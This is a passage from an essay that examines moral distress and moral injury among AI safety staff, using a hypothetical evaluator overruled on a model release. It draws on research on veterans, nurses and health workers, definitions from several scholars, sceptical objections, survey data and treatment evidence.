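*Moral Injury in Gaza* (Irfan, Abu Alamrain and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite emphasis in a wartime survey of 140 health workers, more than half of them medical students. Seventy-six per cent had witnessed colleagues' moral violations and 47% felt betrayed, while 28% said they had acted against their own values. On questions scored from 1 to 5, answers about lost trust averaged about 3.0 and answers about shame about 2.2. This fits the theory, since people who had mostly witnessed or suffered wrongs reported more distrust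 than shame. However, the respondents were volunteers recruited online, and the survey included only two questions about shame.

The evidence on suicide is less clear. In *The National Health and Resilience in Veterans Study* (2020), American combat veterans' own transgressions were associated with current suicidal thoughts, and betrayal was associated with suicide attempts after deployment, even after adjustment for combat severity. But *Moral injury, perceived burdensomeness, thwarted belongingness, and suicidal ideation* (2026) reports no direct effect of betrayal on suicidal thoughts in more recent veterans. Wrongdoing had a small indirect effect through the feeling of being a burden to others.

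The source of the betrayal may matter too. In the 2018 study of American veterans, betrayal helped explain why military sexual trauma was associated with PTSD and depression, but it did not help explain the effects of combat. There is fairly good evidence that guilt and shame follow a person's own acts and that distrust follows betrayal, but much less reason to think that either form of moral injury is always more dangerous.

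### The relational critique

Acampora and colleagues argue that the research went wrong after 2009. Shay had described a broken relationship between leaders and subordinates, but most later researchers looked for damaged beliefs in the individual. They paid little attention to the other people in the relationship or to the organisation.

One argument against models of moral injury that start from a single shattering event is that they fit some veterans' cases badly. Tyler Boudreau, a Marine who served in Iraq in 2004, considers himself morally injured but does not trace the injury to any single high-stakes event. He blames the long experience of soldiering and of dealing with civilians under occupation. Other veterans cite sexism, racism or the waste of military money.

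Acampora and colleagues also point out that people see others violate their moral beliefs every day without injury, so a violated belief cannot fully explain moral injury. Beliefs are also hard to study because people may be unable to describe their own. Relationships are easier to observe, since team members can notice when somebody stops checking on the others after a mission or no longer speaks honestly in a debriefing.

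If Acampora and colleagues' theory is right, then among people who went through similar events, the kind of relationship that broke should predict the severity of the injury better than the kind of event. Researchers could test this, but nobody has yet. Acampora and colleagues work in philosophy and related fields, and they present their proposal as a starting point for clinical researchers.

Some of their evidence is weak. They note that leading treatments already try to repair relationships, but Litz reports that no trial has yet tested a treatment with moral injury as the outcome. The survey of Veterans Affairs staff supports them slightly, since workers who strongly disagreed that management supported their health and safety were more than six times as likely to have persistent burnout as those who strongly agreed. But burnout is not moral injury, and exhausted people may judge their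 managers more severely.

Accidents are also hard to explain with this theory. Litz and Walker describe a man who opens his car door without checking the mirror, and a child on a bicycle hits the door and later dies. The man had no relationship with the child that could break. Acampora and colleagues include a person's relationship with himself, which would cover the driver, but including it also brings back much of the inner life they wanted to make less central.

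Their critique is more convincing as a correction than as a replacement, since Litz and Walker already describe the loss of trusting relationships as the core of moral injury. It remains disputed whether that loss causes the injury or follows from it, and the answer may differ between a betrayed subordinate and a guilty driver.

### Two versions of the evaluator's story

The hypothetical evaluator can meet Shay's conditions without fitting the 2009 model. Suppose she learns after the release that her leaders never intended to consider a delay, whatever her tests found. They had legitimate authority, the stakes were high, and they pretended to weigh a danger they had already decided to ignore. She now expects managers to lie to her and is angry most of the time, but she does not blame herself, because she reported what she found and asked for more time. The 2009 wording covers her exposure,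 since she learned about a serious wrong, but the model's sequence from guilt and shame to self-condemnation does not explain her suffering.

In another version of this case, her leaders read her results carefully, gave honest reasons for their decision and listened to her objections, and she still respects them. Months later, she decides that her work on the public safety report reassured people about a model she believed was unsafe. If she thinks she gave way under the pressure of one deadline, guilt may lead her to insist on fuller disclosure next time, but if she thinks she is a coward, shame may lead her to avoid her friends and hide what she does for a living. This version fits the 2009 model but does not meet Shay's test, because nobody betrayed her.

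The original case is less clear than either version. Litz counts being compelled by leaders to cover up grave mistakes as a possible cause of moral injury. The employee's work on the report does not fit this description, because the report presented her results accurately and nobody has shown that the release was a mistake. Whether her leaders' decision could be a betrayal needs a separate argument.

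The consensus definition would exclude the version in which she blames herself, because the release was not inhumane in any ordinary sense and nobody has yet suffered from it. The version in which her leaders deceived her might qualify under the betrayal clause if she had trusted them and her sense of betrayal was "utter".

In either version, the effect must also be lasting and serious. If the evaluator is bitter about the release but works, sleeps and sees her friends as before, Litz and Walker would not call it moral injury. Acampora and colleagues would look at how she deals with the people around her. If she used to bring half-formed worries to her team and now reports only what the procedure requires, her colleagues could notice the change, whether she distrusts her managers or is ashamed of herself.

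## The view that any threat to one's moral beliefs counts

Several ethicists and psychologists think the constraint view and the consensus definition of moral injury leave out people who suffer in much the same way as those they include. These writers have proposed wider definitions that don't require an obstacle, an inhumane act or, in some cases, any wrong. AI safety staff qualify most easily under these definitions.

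### Moral distress without a constraint

Fourie (2017) defines moral distress in *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress?* as a psychological response to a morally challenging situation. Being unable to do what one judges right is only one such situation. Her example is a nurse caring for a terminally ill child whose parents insist on aggressive treatment. If the nurse is sure the treatment should stop, he has what Fourie calls constraint-distress, because the parents' decision prevents him from acting. If neither he nor the parents can tell whether it should stop, he has uncertainty-distress.

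Fourie argues that people care about moral distress largely because it is connected with harm to patients and staff. Doubt about the right treatment can be connected with the same harms, so she sees no reason to call only one kind of distress moral. She accepts that constraint-distress may be especially urgent among nurses, who have less power than doctors and may therefore bear an unfair share of it.

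Campbell, Ulrich and Grady (2018) argue in *A Broader Understanding of Moral Distress* that moral distress differs from other distress at work because the person feels morally compromised or tainted. They define it as "one or more negative self-directed emotions or attitudes", such as guilt or shame, that a person has in response to being involved in a situation she sees as morally undesirable.

They support this definition with six cases that they think the usual definition excludes. In one, a newly qualified surgeon worries that he is harming the complicated patients his hospital keeps assigning to him, but does not know what to do about it. An operating-room nurse is mildly upset each time a surgeon screams at his colleagues, and the effect builds up. An emergency doctor is troubled only on the drive home, when he wonders whether his team should have tried so hard to revive a badly injured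 woman. A bioethics consultant feels guilty after a dilemma in which both choices seemed regrettable. A psychiatrist recommended a drug, and his patient took an overdose of it.

The sixth case, "distress by association", is the closest to AI safety work. A nurse looks after a patient who has joined a research study in the desperate hope that it will prolong his life. She thinks it is wrong for him to continue and tells the researchers, who tell her to stop worrying. She feels guilty about her involvement although she has tried hard to put things right. Hamric would probably count this nurse's distress as moral distress without a wider definition, since she tried to act and failed. Campbell and colleagues give a briefer example that is a better test, in which a doctor is distressed only because she works in a place that gives its patients inadequate care.

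Moti Gorin pointed out that Campbell and colleagues' definition would also count a nurse who feels shame after a male colleague makes a lewd remark about her, even though she is the victim and has done nothing wrong. Campbell and colleagues accepted the objection and added the condition that the person must see her own involvement as morally undesirable.

Morley, Ives and colleagues (2017) give the widest definition of moral distress in *What is ‘moral distress’?*, where they found 20 main definitions in 34 papers. Their own has three conditions: a person experiences a moral event, she experiences psychological distress, and the event directly causes the distress. Morley and two co-authors then interviewed 21 critical care nurses in Britain and identified five kinds of moral event: constraint, uncertainty, dilemma, conflict and tension. A nurse experiences conflict when she openly challenges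 other people's decisions, and tension when she keeps her objection to herself.

Their main example of uncertainty is a senior nurse they call Phoebe. She said that not knowing the right course would "almost probably make me feel worse" than knowing it and being unable to follow it, because she could not argue for anything. But the question was hypothetical, and Phoebe imagined being only partly uncertain. She would know the current treatment was wrong but not what should replace it, so she would already have made a moral judgement.

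By contrast, nurses in an earlier study by Peter and colleagues, which Morley and colleagues reviewed, were often uncertain about aggressive care but had moral distress only when they thought they knew what was right and could not do it. The British interviews are good evidence that uncertainty makes some nurses suffer, but they don't establish whether that suffering should have the same name as the distress Jameton described.

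The wider definitions have not replaced Jameton's. *Mapping the conceptualisation, contributing factors and interventions of moral distress*, a 2026 review of research on African health care, found that most studies still drew on Jameton, though some used Morley's framework.

### Persistence as the difference between distress and injury

VanderWeele and colleagues define moral injury as moral distress that persists. In their account, moral distress arises when an experience disrupts or threatens a person's sense that she, other people, institutions or a higher power are good. It can also arise when an experience disrupts or threatens her beliefs or intuitions about right and wrong, or good and evil.

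On this view, a victim can have a moral injury regardless of who wronged her. A person can have one even if nobody has broken a moral rule, for example when she faces a dilemma with no right answer and begins to doubt her whole understanding of morality. VanderWeele and colleagues also include someone who witnesses an earthquake and can no longer believe that God or the natural order is good.

VanderWeele and colleagues place moral distress and moral injury on a "moral trauma spectrum" with two dimensions, persistence and severity. Distress that soon passes is moral distress, however severe, while distress that continues or keeps returning is moral injury. Moral injury may result from a series of events, so an evaluator who recovers after each release but is distressed again by the next could have a moral injury. They do not say how long distress must last to count as persistent.

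VanderWeele and colleagues propose a "moral injury disorder" at the far end of the spectrum, defined as persistent distress that is out of proportion to the norms of a person's culture or religion and impairs her work, relationships or another important part of her life. The comparison with norms resembles a rule that excludes ordinary bereavement from prolonged grief disorder. They want much more research before anyone treats the disorder as a diagnosis, and they acknowledge the risk of turning moral pain into an illness.

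In December 2024 the American Psychiatric Association adopted something close to their idea of a morally traumatic experience. It added moral problems to a category in its diagnostic manual that had covered religious and spiritual ones. The new wording includes experiences that disrupt a person's sense that she, other people or institutions are good. The manual lists such problems as possible reasons for seeking care, not as mental disorders.

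### Other accounts of how distress becomes injury

The British Medical Association also says that moral injury can develop from moral distress, but only when sustained distress leads to "impaired function or longer-term psychological harm", in the wording quoted by von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues.

However, the association keeps the constraint in its definition of moral distress. Taken literally, this means nobody can develop a moral injury without first being unable to do what they thought was right. The Marine who shot the sniper carrying a baby would not qualify, because he did what he believed his duty required. The association's usage suits doctors in an understaffed hospital much better than it suits soldiers.

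In 2019, Brett Litz and Patricia Kerig proposed a continuum from moral frustration through moral distress to moral injury. Both the events and their effects become more serious along the continuum, so a minor frustration does not become a moral injury merely by lasting a long time. Litz and Walker's later requirement of significant impairment similarly limits moral injury to serious cases.

There is little evidence about how often moral distress leads to moral injury, though all these accounts make it natural to think of distress as an early stage of injury.

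### The evaluator and an undecided colleague

On Fourie's and Morley's definitions, the hypothetical evaluator has moral distress if the dispute over the release distresses her, whether or not she was sure that a delay was morally required. On Campbell and colleagues' definition, she has it only if some of her bad feeling is directed at herself. Campbell and colleagues designed their definition to be broader than Jameton's, but it excludes her if she is furious with her managers and has a clear conscience, a case that Jameton would have counted as moral distress.

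Campbell and colleagues also allow for anticipatory distress, which a person feels because she expects to be involved in something wrong later. The evaluator might feel this about the next release if she expects her managers to refuse her again.

For VanderWeele and colleagues, she has moral distress if the decision makes her doubt the goodness of her company, her managers or herself, and moral injury if the distress lasts. Unlike Litz and Walker, they do not require that the distress impair her daily life.

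VanderWeele and colleagues believe that their definition covers the cases Jameton described, but it could miss a variation on the evaluator's case. Suppose she joined the company expecting it to give in to commercial pressure sometimes. The release upsets her because she thinks it was wrong and she could not stop it, but it does not change her opinion of the company, herself or morality. She has moral distress in Jameton's sense, although nothing has threatened her moral beliefs.

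Another case is a colleague on the policy team who joined because he thought careful people should build powerful AI before careless people did. He is no longer convinced, and he lies awake wondering whether the company should exist. Nobody has constrained or deceived him, and he does not think he has done anything wrong.

Fourie would say he has uncertainty-distress. VanderWeele and colleagues would say he has moral distress, because his doubts threaten his sense that the company is good, and moral injury if they still trouble him a year later. Campbell and colleagues' definition is harder to apply because it requires him to see his situation as morally undesirable, and he has not decided whether it is. They would probably include him if he suspected he was helping to do harm and felt guilty about it.

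### Whether the definitions have become too wide

A wide definition has practical advantages. It stops an employer from overlooking the undecided colleague just because he cannot name a decision he wanted to change. It may also reveal problems sooner. Burgart and Kruse (2016), in *Moral Distress in Clinical Ethics*, compare minor cases to warning signs that an institution could act on before they add up to something worse.

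Critics reply that such a broad term explains very little. Wocial (2016), in *A Misunderstanding of Moral Distress*, objects that Campbell and colleagues reduce moral distress to feeling bad about being caught in a morally undesirable situation. She considers it a response to failing to act when one has a professional responsibility to do so. She suggests that a broader term, such as "a troubled conscience", could include moral distress.

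Wocial also argues that several of the six cases do not support a new definition. She regards the emergency doctor's case as moral learning, because he is reflecting on his practice and may stop sooner next time. She thinks the new surgeon already fits the usual definition, because he feels powerless and doubts himself, which she counts as an internal constraint. Her point about the doctor is persuasive, but her point about the surgeon is less so, because the narrow definition is no longer very narrow if not knowing what to do can count as an internal constraint.

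She calls the idea of anticipatory distress "absurd" because she thinks everyone should expect moral difficulty at work and prepare for it. But people can prepare for a difficulty and still suffer from expecting it.

Some defenders of the narrow definition also argue that "moral distress" should keep the meaning Jameton gave it when he coined it as a technical term for constrained judgement. Morley, Bradbury-Jones and Ives (2020), in *Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress*, answer that a term's origin is a poor reason to preserve its meaning if a change would make it more useful. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the broader definition is more useful.

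Comparing the evaluator with an AI company employee who does no safety work shows the difficulty. Suppose a salesperson joined the company because of its public promises, has concluded that it cares mainly about money, and has been unhappy about this for a year. This has done lasting damage to the salesperson's belief that the company is good. On VanderWeele and colleagues' definition, the salesperson, the overruled evaluator, and a disillusioned employee of a bank or a charity could all have a moral injury.

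VanderWeele and colleagues can reply that persistence and severity separate serious cases from ordinary disappointment. Many disillusioned employees change jobs or stop minding, and their distress does not last. The researchers also argue that distress that lasts and threatens a person's moral understanding must be fairly severe. They accept that others may prefer to call the mildest cases "moral pain" or "moral stress".

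This reply is good enough for a therapist, who needs to know how badly someone is suffering and for how long. It does not distinguish the evaluator from the salesperson, because each could suffer as badly and for as long as the other. They differ in what happened, since the evaluator found a danger, asked for more time and could not get it.

Fourie has a better answer. She would keep the wide term but record each kind of distress separately. She thinks defenders of the narrow view would be right to object only if researchers added all the kinds together. Campbell and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can study one type at a time, as they have long done with constraint. The evaluator would then have constraint-distress, her undecided colleague would have uncertainty-distress, and both would be recorded separately from the salesperson's distress.

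Brown and Solbakk accept that studying separate types answers the practical worry, but still object that the wide definition does not identify any experience that people would recognise as their own. In the psychiatrist's case, they count only his feeling that he must still prevent the death as moral distress, while Campbell and colleagues' definition also covers his sense of responsibility for the death.

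Even if the types are recorded separately, constraint also still matters in deciding what to do, because the response depends on whether the person was constrained. Fourie herself suggests that an uncertain nurse may need an ethics consultation, unlike one who is constrained. An AI company that knew only how many of its staff were morally distressed could not tell whether to change how it decides on releases or to discuss more frankly why it builds AI at all.

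## The view that this is ordinary work strain or a working conscience

Even if the hypothetical evaluator sleeps badly before each release, resents her managers and feels guilty about the public safety report, sceptics can still see no need for the terms "moral distress" and "moral injury". Many people in demanding jobs lose sleep and resent their managers, and someone who helped to leave a fact out of a report perhaps ought to feel guilty. Sceptics also think the terms can do harm by making a disagreement or a duty seem like an illness.

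### A survey of people who work on high-stakes problems

The most relevant figures come from a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking. He discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety. The survey covered people who work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), on animal welfare, and on building the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. About 60 to 110 people answered each question; the number varied because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The figures combine all these groups, so they don't show results for AI safety workers alone, let alone for staff at AI companies.

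Most respondents found the work psychologically hard. Sixty-eight per cent had trouble switching off, 60% had impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job), 59% reported some burnout, 56% guilt, and 54% anxiety or worry. The median respondent ticked six problems from a list. Forty-five per cent had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. But very few appeared to have a clinical disorder such as major depression.

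These results fit the sceptical view. The most common complaint, trouble switching off, is familiar in many jobs that raise no moral questions. Greenberg and Rodriguez discussed guilt, the apparent exception, largely as guilt about resting. Rodriguez described a feeling that rest is undeserved or self-indulgent, and one respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" because the world's needs are effectively unlimited.

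A person who feels guilty about taking Sunday off has set herself a standard she cannot meet. No institution has stopped her from doing what is right, and no leader has betrayed her, so her guilt fits neither Jameton's definition of moral distress nor Shay's of moral injury. Brown and Solbakk might still count it as moral distress, since she feels she must keep working and has run into human limits. But a definition that broad would cover almost every conscientious person, as sceptics complain.

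Some of the 56% may feel guilty about what their employers do. A tick beside "guilt" doesn't show the cause, so a future survey could ask people what they feel guilty about.

There is also some evidence of strain that shorter hours would not relieve. Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and gathered that some patients could no longer relate well to close friends because they disagreed about the work. For example, friends may disagree about whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI, and one may believe that the other is contributing to a catastrophe. This evidence is second-hand, and therapists mostly meet people who are already struggling. But it concerns a moral question that most overworked people do not face.

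### The comparison with early-career academics

People then debated online whether AI safety work is unusually hard on those who do it. One participant compared Greenberg's figures with those for young academics and found them similar. In *Nature*'s survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In its 2019 survey of 6,320 doctoral students, 78% put work-life balance among their top five concerns. A pooled analysis of nine studies found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of doctoral students, while 29% of Greenberg's respondents reported feeling hopeless or depressed.

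The participant suspected that people in AI safety blame their distress on the importance of their work partly because that explanation is flattering. Long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers might explain much of the distress. If so, AI safety organisations could use remedies that researchers have already studied in universities.

Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Young academics have poor pay, too much competition for jobs and little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those problems, something else must be the cause, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

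This argument depends on jobs in AI safety being secure, and many are not. One estimate put the number of full-time workers at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at about 1,100 in 2025. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, followed up 18 researchers five months after their extended fellowships. About a third were doing independent research and three were unemployed.

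Job insecurity explains the distress of these fellows better than that of staff at AI companies. An evaluator with a permanent, well-paid job may still work long hours and compete for status, but she does not have to apply for her next post every few months. The figures are also hard to compare because the surveys measured different things, such as whether people named work-life balance as a concern and whether they were unable to switch off in the evening.

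A better comparison would be between safety staff and product engineers at the same company, who face the same release dates. If the engineers were just as distressed, the sceptics would have a strong case. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and researchers have not yet validated a questionnaire for AI staff that they could use to make it.

### Whether burnout already covers it

Some sceptics may accept that safety staff suffer but think "burnout" describes it well enough. Morley notes that moral distress tends to occur together with burnout, and the survey of US Veterans Affairs staff found the same of moral injury. This overlap might mean that the terms describe a single condition.

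Professional bodies increasingly reject this view. The American Medical Association's *Moral injury is a distinct threat to physician well-being* (2026) announced a policy that treats burnout, moral distress and moral injury as distinct but overlapping. On the association's account, moral injury can result when the conflicts behind moral distress persist and damage a doctor's sense of meaning, identity and integrity. The association's delegates adopted the policy, so it is better evidence of how doctors see their troubles than of how many separate conditions they have.

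The same argument appears in research on other occupations. *Moral injury in animal care workers* argues that burnout and compassion fatigue (exhaustion from caring for those who suffer) do not cover the harm people experience when their work threatens their values.

A correlation cannot show which explanation is right, because moral conflict may itself exhaust people. But the two explanations predict different patterns. If the evaluator is burned out, her trouble should get worse when she works longer hours. If she is in moral distress, it should get worse when her managers refuse a delay and ease when they accept her advice, however busy she is. Short, regular staff surveys could show which pattern is more common, if staff trusted the company enough to answer honestly.

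### Claims of moral injury from office workers

Other sceptics worry more about the effects of using the terms than about their accuracy. Ahmed (2026), who has assessed psychiatric claims for workplace injuries, reports in *A popular but unhelpful diagnosis* that in recent years he has seen more workers whose therapists attribute their troubles to moral injury, in fields ranging from teaching to corporate management. Many of these workers do not meet the criteria for PTSD. His main objection is that not every painful experience at work is an illness, and that treating such experiences as illness may leave people without the moral vocabulary to make sense of them.

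Many of these workers do not have PTSD, but this is only weak evidence that they have no moral injury, because a person can have a moral injury without PTSD. Ahmed also sees only people who have made claims, and so cannot tell how common moral injury is in offices.

His worry about vocabulary is more serious. A compensation system pays for injuries, so it gives an employee a reason to describe a dispute with her managers as damage to her health. The company can then dispute her symptoms without discussing whether its decision was right. Winning a claim would not get the evaluator the delay she wanted.

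Researchers now apply the term "moral injury" to a wider range of people than they once did. *Moral Injury in Elite Sport* lists abuse survivors, social workers, bullied employees and Japanese students who play sport, among others. For *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care*, Smith, Peterson and colleagues (2026) held six group discussions with 33 researchers, clinicians and spiritual carers who specialise in moral injury. Some of them feared "concept creep", in which a term covers so much that it loses its force. But most rejected the view that moral injury must come from a single high-stakes event, and some described harm that builds up slowly.

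Office work can also involve more than disappointment with an employer. ThePrint describes an employee of a bank in Istanbul who emailed colleagues after a disaster, saying he felt the bank had put profit before clients who were victims of the disaster. He later killed himself. The bank strongly denied his allegations, and the email is not enough to infer that a moral conflict caused his death. But his complaint was a serious one about how an institution treated people in need, and a rule that excluded office workers from moral injury would rule it out without considering what he described.

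### Whether the terms teach people that they are powerless

Sceptics in nursing have long made a related complaint. According to Morley, the nursing scholar Paley argued in 2004 that the idea of moral distress sustains a favourite story in which nurses are suffering victims who are not free to act morally. A nurse who learns this story may stop looking for ways to influence decisions. Johnstone and Hutchinson went further, calling for nurses to abandon the concept. They thought nurses who assume their own judgements are right will not develop the skills to discuss ethics with doctors, and so will have even less say in decisions.

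The complaint could apply to AI companies. An evaluator who describes herself as morally distressed may not go on to ask what evidence her managers had that she did not, or use her company's channels for objections. Colleagues who share her view may confirm it without testing it.

Morley accepts part of this criticism and urges nurses to use the power they have. But she also thinks some distress arises because one group makes decisions that another has to live with. Nurses can't change that arrangement by changing their attitude. The evaluator is in a similar position because her leaders set the release date, however skilfully she argues.

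Paley's criticism is a reason to use the term carefully, but it is weak grounds for denying that constraints exist. An employer can find out whether its evaluators really are powerless by checking how often objections from safety staff have changed a release.

### What the American diagnostic manual says

Fears that psychiatry is turning conscience into an illness grew after the American Psychiatric Association added moral problems to its diagnostic manual. The change did not create a new disorder, despite the misleading title of a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health news item, *Moral injury officially recognized as mental health condition*.

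The manual's September 2025 update expanded the category and renamed it "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", according to the Human Flourishing Program (2025), the Harvard research group that worked for the change. The group says the manual now recognises moral struggles as deserving clinical attention "without pathologizing them".

The category is one of the manual's Z codes. *Defining Moral Injury* explains that clinicians use these codes to note a further issue that may be affecting a patient's condition. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* that a moral problem may be a moral dilemma, moral distress or moral injury. A therapist could therefore use the code for the evaluator without calling her ill or deciding which of the three she had.

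Psychiatry has not made moral injury a disorder, though sceptics who say it has do have some reason to worry that it will. Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Moral Injury the Defining Problem of Our Time?* (2026) quotes Jennifer Wortham, who led the campaign for the code. Her team knew there was not enough research to support a full diagnosis, and she described the code as a base from which to build it. Some of the same researchers have already proposed a "moral injury disorder".

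Omar Reda, a psychiatrist interviewed for the same article, is cautiously optimistic about the code but fears that clinicians will "overpathologize, overdiagnose, and overmedicate" people who have no mental illness. Wortham answers that nobody is treating morality itself as a disease. She thinks people who have caused others pain can develop depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts over time, and that these should be classified as a disorder. But depression and anxiety disorders are already diagnoses, so a new one would be useful only if it helped people whom the existing ones miss.

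The experts interviewed by Smith and colleagues disagreed about whether many people impaired by moral injury would not qualify for an existing diagnosis. One clinician expected that most would qualify for one, such as depression, PTSD or a substance-use disorder. Others said that some would not, and could then be refused care. Several feared that a diagnosis of moral injury would make recovery the patient's responsibility and hide what the organisation had done. *Moral orienting systems* gives the same warning about the 2025 change, arguing that moral emotions are often valid signs of trouble in an organisation.

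One of the experts suggested revising existing codes so that people could get care without a new diagnosis. The discussions took place in March and April 2025, a few months before the manual's update made roughly this change. The compromise is sensible, at least until somebody shows that diagnosing a separate disorder would lead to better treatment.

### Guilt that is accurate

A sceptic can also argue that some guilt should last until the person has acted on it. Suppose the evaluator concludes that readers of the safety report had a right to know that she asked for a delay. If she is right, her guilt is an accurate response to what she did, and she may still be able to correct the report. A therapist who relieved her guilt while the report stayed the same would have helped her but left the public without information it was owed.

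Many specialists in moral injury share some of this view. Participants in Smith and colleagues' study said that moral pain may show that a person's moral faculties are working, and that it can prompt people to repair what they have damaged. Morley reports a suggestion, which she traces to the philosopher Daniel Tigard, that moral distress is a natural response that people should welcome. She replies that when people face it every day because of their jobs, it is an occupational hazard that their employers have a duty to address.

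People have to check whether their guilt is accurate before acting on it. Greenberg compares guilt to a smoke detector that goes off when people feel they have broken a moral standard, and recommends asking whether they really have. Someone who feels guilty for not working 80 hours a week will probably find that no reasonable standard requires it. The evaluator may find that her report did break a reasonable standard, in which case she needs to amend it more than she needs to change her attitude to rest.

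Guilt can also be justified but excessive. One participant in Smith and colleagues' discussions described people who carry more than their fair share of a moral burden that belongs to a community. The evaluator would be doing this if she took all the blame for a release that her leaders approved and dozens of colleagues worked on. The same participant described the reverse problem, in which people refuse or are unable to feel moral pain when they should, so low distress among safety staff is not always a good sign.

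Even accurate guilt can lead to lasting harm. Borges and colleagues describe a veteran who killed a child while returning fire at an enemy who had taken cover behind women and children. He blames himself, and years later his own children remind him of the killing. He avoids them, which brings brief relief but distances him from them. Some therapists would ask whether his self-blame is rational and try to reduce it. Borges and colleagues would leave that judgement to him and help him stay close to his children even when he is ashamed. They treat the withdrawal as the injury, so he could be right to feel guilty and still need help.

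Acting on one's conscience is good advice for an evaluator who has not yet asked for a correction to the report. It is much less useful to one who asked for a delay, gave her reasons and was refused, because being unable to act is the problem Jameton wanted to name. Sceptics can tell her to try again or resign, but they cannot say she merely needs to listen to her conscience.

### What therapies and workplace programmes have achieved

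The risk of an unnecessary diagnosis might be worth taking if treatment for moral injury worked well, but the evidence so far is limited. Borges and colleagues tested their form of acceptance and commitment therapy in a randomised pilot trial with 74 veterans who had served in war zones. The current version has 12 group sessions and three individual ones. In one exercise, patients imagine a tug-of-war with their moral pain across a pit and consider letting go of the rope. The veterans found the therapy acceptable, the researchers could deliver it online, and it may have improved how patients functioned in their relationships and daily lives. The pilot was designed to prepare for a larger trial, which is now under way, not to prove that the therapy works.

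Researchers have also run randomised trials of four other therapies:

- Adaptive Disclosure, in which patients write a letter to a person they harmed
- Impact of Killing, which helps patients question harmful beliefs about having killed
- Trauma Informed Guilt Reduction, which examines how patients judge their own guilt
- Building Spiritual Strength, in which patients address an empty chair as part of seeking forgiveness from a higher power

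Williamson's 2025 review, *Moral injury prevention and intervention*, found no treatment good enough to serve as a standard. The first two of these therapies showed promise, while spiritual approaches had mixed results. Most of the studies were small and concerned the armed forces, and researchers measured moral injury inconsistently. Litz observes that no trial has used moral injury itself as the outcome, which further weakens the evidence.

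However, one of Williamson's findings counts against the sceptics. Standard PTSD treatments, such as prolonged exposure, in which patients repeatedly return to a traumatic memory, often work poorly for moral injury and may make guilt or shame worse. If that is right, a therapist needs to know whether a patient's trouble is moral, whatever they call it. The finding matters less for the evaluator, who is unlikely to have PTSD.

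Workplace programmes aim to help staff before they need treatment. Morley describes Schwartz Rounds, meetings where health care staff discuss the emotional challenges of their work. A study that followed staff over time found that those who attended had a statistically significant improvement in psychological wellbeing, more empathy for patients and colleagues, and positive changes in how they worked. The improvement in wellbeing may still have been small, and it does not prove that moral distress fell. American hospitals have tried other methods, including guided conversations about ethics and a consultation service for staff with moral distress.

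These programmes can help people talk about a decision but cannot change who makes it. The American Medical Association says doctors' wellbeing requires more than individual coping strategies, and Williamson recommends better working conditions, fairer workloads and leaders who make it safe to speak up. These proposals are reasonable, but Williamson found very little research on prevention, so their effectiveness is still unproven.

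Nobody appears to have tested any of these therapies or programmes on office workers. The pilot trial enrolled veterans, most other treatment research is military, and the workplace programmes were for health care staff. The corporate managers Ahmed describes, or an evaluator at an AI company, may therefore receive a label with no proven treatment for people like them.

Working on the problem itself may help safety staff as much as talking about their feelings. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began to work on the risks that worried them. In the online debate about his survey, someone from another safety-critical industry recalled regular meetings where people responsible for the same kind of problem at different companies compared what they were seeing and worked out what to do, within the limits of commercial secrecy. Nobody intended the meetings as emotional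 support, but this participant no longer felt alone with a difficult safety issue. One person's memory is weak evidence, but AI companies could easily try such meetings, and evaluators might learn whether their counterparts elsewhere would also have asked for a delay.

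## Whether people who are free to resign are constrained

Sceptics can object that an evaluator who is overruled about a release could resign. If she thinks the release is wrong but keeps her job, her part in it looks like a choice rather than the inability to act that Jameton described.

### The argument from freedom to resign

A soldier who leaves his unit can go to prison. A nurse works under doctors, needs a licence, and may live near only one hospital. An experienced safety researcher usually earns far more than a nurse and can look for work at a rival company, a university or a non-profit.

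Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, quote a software engineer who believed developers have a responsibility to be stubborn about ethics because they can easily find other work. He said that during the 2008 financial crash, every developer he knew either kept their job or found another within a week or two.

Unlike soldiers, AI safety staff are free to resign, but so are nurses, and researchers often ask morally distressed nurses whether they intend to. Jameton called nurses constrained even though they could quit. If freedom to resign ruled out constraint, it would rule out most of the cases he wanted to describe. The sceptic therefore has to argue that safety staff lose less by leaving than nurses do, which is a difference of degree.

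The argument that staff are free to resign also does not rule out moral injury, and may make one form of it more likely. In the 2009 account by Litz and colleagues, people who have done wrong suffer most when they blame a permanent flaw in their own character. An evaluator who could have left at any time is less able than a soldier to tell herself that she had no choice, so convincing her that she was free may also give her a reason for shame.

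### What resigning would achieve

Whether the evaluator is constrained depends on what she thinks she must do. If she thinks she must not help to release the model, she can act on that judgement by resigning, and only what she would lose by leaving could stop her. If she thinks the release must wait until the safeguards are stronger, resigning does not help, because her leaders control the date whether she stays or goes.

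In many of the standard nursing cases, the nurses want to get something done rather than to avoid doing wrong themselves. The nurses who were sure that a violent patient with dementia should have some sedation could not have got it for him by resigning, because other nurses would have given him the same treatment.

Widder and colleagues found that resignations sometimes stop a project, but often do not. One respondent reported that "the company hired someone else" and thought it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do the work badly. The chief executive of the software company Palantir said that some of his favourite employees had left over its work for US immigration enforcement, but the contract continued. But one interviewee believed his departure had doomed a project because nobody else on it could develop software well. Another heard that his client had cancelled the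 work after he quit.

Those two projects depended heavily on one person. A large AI company has other people who can run evaluations, and the evaluator in the hypothetical case has already handed over her results. Her resignation two weeks before the release would probably not delay it.

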